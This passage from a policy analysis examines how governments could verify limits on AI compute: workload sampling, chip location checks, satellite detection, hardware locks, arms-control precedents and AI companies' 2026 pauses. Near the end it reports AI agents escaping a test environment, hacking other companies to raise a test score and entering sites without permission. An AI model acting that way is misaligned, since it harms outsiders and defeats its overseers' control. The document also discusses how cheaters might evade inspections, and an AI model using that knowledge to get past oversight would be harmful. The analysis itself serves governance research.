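A larger cluster does not need more records, but the same percentage of its work represents more compute. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 200 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 200 chips could do about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is well within a limit of 10^25 but more than twice a limit of 10^24.

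The draft also covers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement true without revealing anything else. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) had correctly processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At that speed, 100 chips checking a 200,000-chip cluster could show each day, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.028% of its requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips. These proofs cannot yet reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips.

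All these odds assume that a check recognizes every false record and passes every true one. One reader of the draft doubted this, because repeating a computation exactly requires all the software in the data center to behave predictably. Cankaya replied that software for running finished models usually does. The reader accepted this but still thought training would be much harder to check, since each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests checking inference first and testing finished models until engineers can verify training.

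False alarms are a further difficulty. Cankaya's draft proposes using AI programs to judge whether the sampled work was permitted, and two readers objected that these programs would often be wrong. A cheater could then pass off a real violation as a false alarm, as some players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment hoped to do. The draft calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure to investigate each one, but leaves the procedure for later work.

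### Finding the chips

The draft's system checks only clusters that inspectors know about. Cankaya agrees with a reader that tracking chips is a separate and essential task.

The most developed tools for tracking chips come from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the server gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or an indirect route can also cause a delay.

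Engineers have tried a basic version of location checks on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected, so they cannot detect a theft during shipping. A capable smuggler might also falsify the timing data the checks rely on. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

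Inspectors can also visit, but they can be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers they had already shipped, and the copies had manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, which an owner could not easily do if the chips were in another country.

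These checks show where a chip is, but not what it is doing. They also start from a list of chips sold, and existing lists have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the data centers that house just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for very large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of chips, which would still leave about 300,000 unaccounted for.

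An inspector without a complete list has to look for buildings. Table 12 shows how visible each site is and how long it would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, again assuming that each chip averages 40% of 10^15 operations per second. The last column applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

Table 12. Size and visibility of an undeclared site

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding it from a satellite |
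|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Almost none |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not completely rule out a deliberately concealed site, even one with 100,000 chips, though hiding one that large would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research suggests.

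### Hardware that prevents a breach

Hashes, location checks and satellite images can reveal a prohibited training run, but they cannot stop it. Some engineers want to build limits into the chips.

One such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data and enforce limits the parties had agreed on, such as a maximum number of operations. A related design would spread thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ansari notes that 10,000 of these locks would take up less than 1% of an H100. FlexHEG instead relies on one processor for monitoring and enforcement, and nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip.

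Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become common enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If one government controlled a lock that can stop a chip, it could also use the lock as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

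Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a different approach in an article that Mint published in October 2026. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that can run approved models but are not practical for training new ones. One way to make such a chip is to build a model's weights permanently into its circuits. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. The professors belong to a larger group that produced a report on the idea, and they believe such a pause could last a decade or more.

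Some companies already make chips for a single model, but such a chip loses its value when a better model appears. The professors argue that a pause would remove this drawback, since approved models would stay in use for longer. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes recent work on storing weights in the pattern of a chip's metal wires, which could make the approach affordable for large models. A chip with built-in weights doesn't have to fetch them repeatedly from memory, but it still has to move other data during a computation, which limits the savings.

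Such chips would change the race more directly than an inspection can. In Table 1, A can get 12 by racing because it has the means to race. If A had only inference chips, it would first have to obtain or make others, which would take time and give B more chance to notice. But a secret stock of older chips would become more valuable, because the rival would have nothing to match it. The Berkeley professors acknowledge that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips. It would also require strict monitoring of chip factories.

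A government that trusts none of these methods could insist that its rival's chips stay switched off under inspectors' watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, because the owner would lose the income from running finished models. This would make cheating more tempting. If the loss lowered the value of mutual restraint in Table 1 from 10 to 9, the chance of detection needed to deter a secret race would rise from 18% to 27%.

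### When less compute is enough

A limit on compute is useful only while dangerous AI requires a lot of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit that works today may later allow the systems it was meant to prevent.

Falling compute requirements would eventually move a dangerous project down the rows of Table 12. Suppose a capability currently takes 10,000 hidden chips 290 days to produce. If the compute needed for it halves every year, 1,000 chips could produce it in the same 290 days about 3.3 years from now. If the compute halves every eight months, they could do so about 2.2 years from now. The project would then fit into a building that satellites probably could not pick out, even if the inspectors were as good as before. The hardwired pause has a similar weakness because, according to the proposal, its length depends partly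 on how fast training becomes more efficient.

Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would bring more companies and more small sites under the rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests they might also have to restrict research on algorithms. That would be harder to check than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for forbidden new methods. It acknowledges that a secret data center could develop and use such methods without the inspectors seeing the code. AI systems can also do research, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident that none was doing forbidden research.

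Distributed training causes a related problem because it splits a run among several sites, each of which can be too small to attract attention. According to Ansari, developers have used such methods for models with up to 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the most advanced ones. Software that recognizes training also becomes less accurate when a developer divides the work among several cloud companies. If an agreement allowed distributed training between declared data centers, inspectors would have to check the very large flow of data between them. Cankaya thinks they could do this by sampling the connections at random, without telling the prover which ones they had chosen.

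Claims about compute still have some value as methods improve. A developer with better algorithms can usually do even more with more chips, so a cap still holds back the largest projects. But each year, developers can infer less about what a rival's AI can do from proof that the rival stayed below a fixed number of operations.

### Detection in time

In Gan's main example, deterring a secret advance requires at least a 32% chance of detecting it within 12 months. If engineers build the system in Cankaya's draft and it works as intended, daily samples could easily give a higher chance than that of detecting undeclared work in a known cluster.

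A cheater would choose the route where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a secret run in a declared cluster but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster in time, the cheater would use the hidden cluster and face only the 20% chance. No public research gives a reliable estimate of the chance of finding a hidden site in time. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month (Table 12), so inspectors would probably have to find it while it was under construction. A site with 10,000 chips would give them most of a year but would be easier to hide.

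*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a violator could reach dangerous capabilities faster under a high compute limit, because the models it already has could help build their successors. A low limit would therefore give inspectors longer to respond, but they would also have to find much smaller clusters.

Investigating a finding also takes time. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a faulty cable or an error in the inspectors' software. If the two governments took three months to agree on the cause, a 12-month window would leave nine months to find the problem and respond.

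For now, governments would have to rely mostly on satellites, sales records, intelligence agencies and people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip use through the companies' existing monitoring systems. Inspections could start much sooner than a system based on new chips, and they might detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training. But they would also show a rival government much of what the companies most want to keep secret.

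## What arms control shows about checking and restraint

Governments have often had to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors into places where they keep secrets. Their choices offer some evidence on whether checking leads to restraint or merely results from a decision to hold back.

### Why arms control is rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its economic output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less, when they could settle their disputes on the same terms without paying for the weapons. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, cannot be the whole explanation, because a country that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere.

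Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees the base's defenses. Access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, country B can arm itself and country A can watch. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend money on new weapons, which it may or may not manage to build. Once B has them, A must offer it more to avoid a conflict. Without an agreement, B therefore arms, and A may attack or arm in response. (An appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the main results to two countries that can both arm.)

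An agreement would save both countries these costs. A rewards B for holding back and withdraws the reward if it learns that B has cheated. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, k its cost, G what B gains from the new weapons, and S the most that A can offer as a reward. Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B complies if

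[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, multiplied by the reward B would lose. A successful attempt always comes to light, because B shows off its new weapons to get a better offer. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If λ is 10%, k is 0.2, G is 10 and S is 2, then τ must be at least 33%.

Table 13 shows what can happen when deterrence requires that 33%. The percentages are illustrative, but Coe and Vaynman explain the historical cases this way.

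Table 13. When rivals can agree (33% chance of detection needed)

| Detection by A's own spies and satellites | Most detection B can safely allow | Result | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Does not matter | Agreement without inspections | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| 10% | 60% | Agreement with inspections | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
| 10% | 25% | No agreement | Iraq after 1991; armies and air forces between the world wars |

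In Coe and Vaynman's model, two countries could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Gan's results are less encouraging, partly because monitoring in his model is expensive and never instant, while Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible.

In their model, verification affects behavior. They exclude countries that would not have armed anyway, so B refrains from arming only because of the agreement. But they also assume that conflict always destroys value, so the rivals always have something to gain from a deal. People disagree about whether this is true of rivals in AI.

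### Secrets that got in the way

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work and handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear what inspectors might pass on. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

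Iraq had held back on weapons for years, but this did nothing to reassure the United States because Iraq could not safely prove it. Coe and Vaynman also claim that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is less certain, since the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found other reasons to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one from its usual sources. Armies could expand quickly by calling up civilians, and aircraft factories could switch from commercial to military production. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material had become, and France might then have doubted Britain's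 promise to defend it.

The powers could have avoided this problem by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that would have badly damaged their economies. The hardwired pause that the Berkeley professors propose is similar in that factories would stop making training chips for anyone.

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. When talks resumed in 1985, the United States proposed close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their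 generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Arguments over inspections delayed the treaty even after the two sides had settled its other terms, which suggests that verification was a real obstacle. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and a leader who wanted an agreement would have been more likely to see the risks of inspection as small.

### Where compute fits

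The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) place 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more when integration is high.

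Table 14. Technologies and agreements in Vaynman and Volpe's study

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

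Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone". The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so each side would have needed to inspect the other's spacecraft closely. A 1984 US government report warned that such inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing sensitive information.

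Nuclear plants are also hard to classify, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But inspectors who visit one learn little about the country's other forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Being open can therefore make a country safer. The same could be true of AI if Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival might attack a superintelligence project.

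Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think the obstacles to controlling it are insurmountable. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, likewise argues that methods for counting and capping weapons do not suit a technology with so many uses. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about a superintelligence project, which they think would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

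Vaynman and Volpe's judgment is about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code, while Katzke and Futerman's is about a dedicated government project. Neither is about compute in general, and Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors from their study.

Compute would score low on their scale for distinguishability. Military and civilian users can buy the same chips and put them in similar buildings, and an owner can switch a cluster to forbidden work by running different software. A compute threshold makes distinguishing permitted from forbidden work somewhat easier. Because it applies to every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to tell large training runs from other work, but not military models from commercial ones.

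Integration is probably the greater problem. One cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and a close inspection could reveal something about all of them. Compute is therefore close to the dead zone at present. Governments could move it toward the position of nuclear technology by requiring companies to do their largest training runs in data centers that handle no other sensitive work.

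Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead restrict how others use AI, since harmful actions are easier to observe than capabilities. But a government could then respond only after the damage was done, which would help little if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage.

### Four cases

Table 15 compares two agreements without agreed inspections, one negotiation that failed over inspections, and one treaty that relied on them.

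Table 15. Checking and restraint in four cases

| Case | What states could check | What checking exposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships, through spies and the press | Little that rivals could not already see | Restraint until the mid-1930s |
| Test ban talks, 1963 | Most tests from a distance, but underground tests only with visits | Places near suspicious tremors | A treaty that still allowed underground tests |
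| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No agreed system of checks | Nothing | A large secret Soviet program |
| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons, through declarations, satellites and visits | Locations of weapons bases | No known major failure to detect cheating |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in the test ban talks of early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An inspection could help settle which it was, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept.

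The gap between three and seven visits could have mattered. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Inspectors would find at least one test 28% of the time with three visits and 55% of the time with seven. If deterrence required a 32% chance of detection, as in Gan's main example, seven visits would be enough but three would not.

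Later that year, the two governments agreed to stop all tests except underground ones, which both continued. They had accepted the limits they could check from a distance and rejected the one that required on-site inspections. This is fairly good evidence that verification affects what rivals can agree on, although both militaries may also have wanted to keep testing.

The naval treaties allow a similar comparison, because the great powers limited ships, which they could observe, but not armies and aircraft, which they could not. This comparison is less clear-cut, since different countries cared most about each kind of force. The treaties also ended for reasons that had little to do with checking. Large warships were no easier to hide in the mid-1930s than in 1922, but Germany and Japan abandoned the limits because of political changes at home.

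The Biological Weapons Convention fits the view that agreements record decisions governments have already made. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, three years before the convention. The Soviet Union signed but secretly ran a large weapons program, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Later talks on an inspection system failed. The technology made inspection difficult, but Daley also mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

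START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, had the most thorough checks of the four. The two sides declared the number, types and locations of their long-range nuclear weapons, then checked each other's declarations. They signed it in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and both had more reason to cooperate. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of a later treaty, New START, in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Relations between the two countries had changed, though the inspection methods still worked.

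### What four cases cannot prove

Governments that accepted inspections may already have wanted restraint for other reasons, which would make verification look more important than it was. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that fear of catastrophe motivated Cold War negotiators, and that later tensions have not produced a comparable fear. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* attributes the end of arms control's "golden age" partly to worsening US-Russian relations.

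The record could also be biased in the opposite direction, making verification look less important than it is. If officials expect that nobody could check an agreement, they may never propose one, and historians will find no failed talks to count.

Several causes can also change at the same time. The superpowers failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had also become easier to tell from civilian rockets once both countries put them in underground silos. But the Soviet Union may simply have found the later agreement more attractive, because a freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, and the Soviets had roughly caught up by 1972.

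Restraint can also last without inspections, as with the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which CNAS (2022), an American research organization, counts as a success. Attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, however, failed. Governments may also sign the same agreement for different reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once.

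Nobody can observe the arms race that would have happened without an agreement. Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, says US-Soviet agreements arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. If so, the historical record could show only modest restraint even though the agreements achieved a great deal.

Internal documents help with some of these problems, because officials have less reason to use verification as an excuse in private. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more about American forces. Such documents are good evidence that this trade-off worried officials, but they cannot show how often rivals would have agreed without it.

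### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments check compliance with three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though undiscovered cheating would not appear in this record. Each of these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned missile, and detected all of them.

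Earlier inspection systems did worse. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the nuclear sites countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. An agreement on compute could fail in the same way if inspectors missed hidden clusters.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons:

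- **Secrecy.** The owners of data centers may not want to reveal where they are, but the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. Engineers would still have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.
- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less. Special hardware on the chips would add to this.
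- **Precedent.** Each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

Baker therefore recommends building a limited system early, with rules that let governments expand it quickly once they have the political will. Under this plan, the political will would have to come from something other than the system itself. Baker also notes that governments have given AI security a fairly low priority and would probably accept less costly verification for it. Governments strengthened nuclear inspections only after 1990, more than 20 years after agreeing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI race may not leave that much time.

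### Better monitoring and what it reveals

In War on the Rocks, Daley argues that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, each country would collect information about the other's chips and how much they are used. Over time, even brief reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, and how quickly the country could mobilize its compute.

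Better AI would help inspectors detect a forbidden run, but it would also help them draw other conclusions from the same reports. A government could store the reports and analyze them years later with more powerful systems, so the country under inspection has to consider what a rival might learn in the future as well as now. If inspectors collect less to protect secrets, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks.

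The INF factory sensor suggests that checking can sometimes improve without revealing more. Daley wants similar protection for compute, with systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it unproven that such systems could work against a hostile state.

Daley also argues that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Some nuclear agreements depended on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader might prefer to keep racing even if compliance could be verified. He thinks an agreement to give warning of large training runs is more plausible when both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last.

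The problem arises when the leader's payoff from a race (R) is higher than its payoff from mutual restraint (C), which is not the case in Table 1. Suppose the leader expects 12 from a race and 10 from mutual restraint, while the follower expects 1 from a race and 10 from mutual restraint. The leader then has no reason to agree to restraint, however good the inspections are.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country pays the other to hold back, which suggests a possible solution. If the follower could transfer 3 points to the leader, perhaps through trade concessions, the leader would get 13 from mutual restraint and the follower 7. Both would do better than in a race. Verification would make it safer for the follower to pay, but the gain they share comes from avoiding the race.

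In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about what checking can add. They argue that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options late in the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. They also find that several kinds of AI agreement are about as easy to verify as their historical counterparts. For example, countries could pool resources in a shared AI project and check it much as they check other international institutions.

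Past treaties offer less guidance for limits on training than for the other kinds of agreement, because an inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about what it is doing without special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains this difficulty in its summary of a report by Harack and colleagues, who think governments could not verify rules on data center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

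*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers, also draws on past cooperation. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments, which could let them cooperate on a wider range of risks. Checks play the same role in an assurance game. The paper describes three approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and says that some methods are much closer to use than others. It also discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. This work could begin before either government had decided to limit its AI, and would give them a starting point if they later did.

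## How AI developers and governments act when restraint cannot be checked

In 2026, several leading AI companies said that how much they could hold back depended on their rivals. Some also slowed down on their own for a few weeks. Their conduct is some evidence about whether developers race because they can't check one another or would race anyway.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic, the American developer of the AI system Claude, used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise when it took effect in February 2026. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet.

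An appendix contains new promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with highly capable models can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
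- If it has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

("Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.)

A company that promises to delay if its competitors are also careful is behaving like a player in an assurance game. A company needs much less trust to delay while it is far ahead, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a promise to delay under either condition does not apply in a close race against competitors whose safeguards are weak or unknown.

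Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether one of these conditions holds. This is harder because the condition requires precautions from "all" such competitors. If Anthropic had four of them and was 90% sure of each one's precautions, independently of the others, it would be only 66% sure of all four.

Checks on compute could supply some of the missing information. If a competitor proved that its chips were doing only inference, and it had no hidden chips, Anthropic would have good evidence that the competitor was not about to produce a highly capable model. The proof would give no information about how good the competitor's safeguards were.

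*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, mentions a justification for the change besides competition: the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the new policy points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones.

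A conditional promise is weak evidence about what a company wants. A developer with the payoffs of Table 1 could make the same promise, because it requires nothing of the developer until the condition is met. Anthropic earlier offered to slow down if every rival did. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Better verification would test such promises, because once rivals could prove that they had held back, Anthropic would have to do the same or visibly break its word.

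### A request for tools and an offer of access

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 initial signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

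According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not promise to do it. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. If that is literally true, proof of a rival's restraint is not enough, and verification tools would have to expose cheating early enough for the others to respond.

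Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
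3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Amodei called the evaluators "the key step" for making any commitment on pace verifiable, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same. OpenAI thus quickly matched a rival's offer, but agreeing to let evaluators in is much easier than agreeing to a slower pace. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call, though he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

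In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding gives information about Anthropic's speed but doesn't prove that it kept to a limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information can make a close race more dangerous.

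Full access has also proved difficult. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less access than an employee would have, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found that states face the same trade-off. It appeared early here, even though the evaluators work for a third party and the companies had volunteered.

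### What the companies paused

Table 16 lists the main interruptions to training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model.

Table 16. Interruptions to AI training

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Security and alignment, after its AI escaped a test environment |
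| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI first interrupted training after an incident it revealed on July 21. Its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to raise their score in a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that OpenAI was slowing the release of new models.

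More incidents preceded the September pause. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, describes an agent that found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without permission.

Pauses like these reveal little about the race. A company whose system is attacking outsiders has reason to stop even if it has no competitors. Continuing to train an unsafe system carries an expected loss, which works like the fine discussed earlier and can make stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. Once the company fixes the system, the old payoffs and the reason to race return. OpenAI's pauses show that it would accept some competitive loss to deal with an immediate danger, but not whether it would show restraint with a system that seemed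 to be working.

Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company denied that any incident had caused it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

### Who could confirm the pauses

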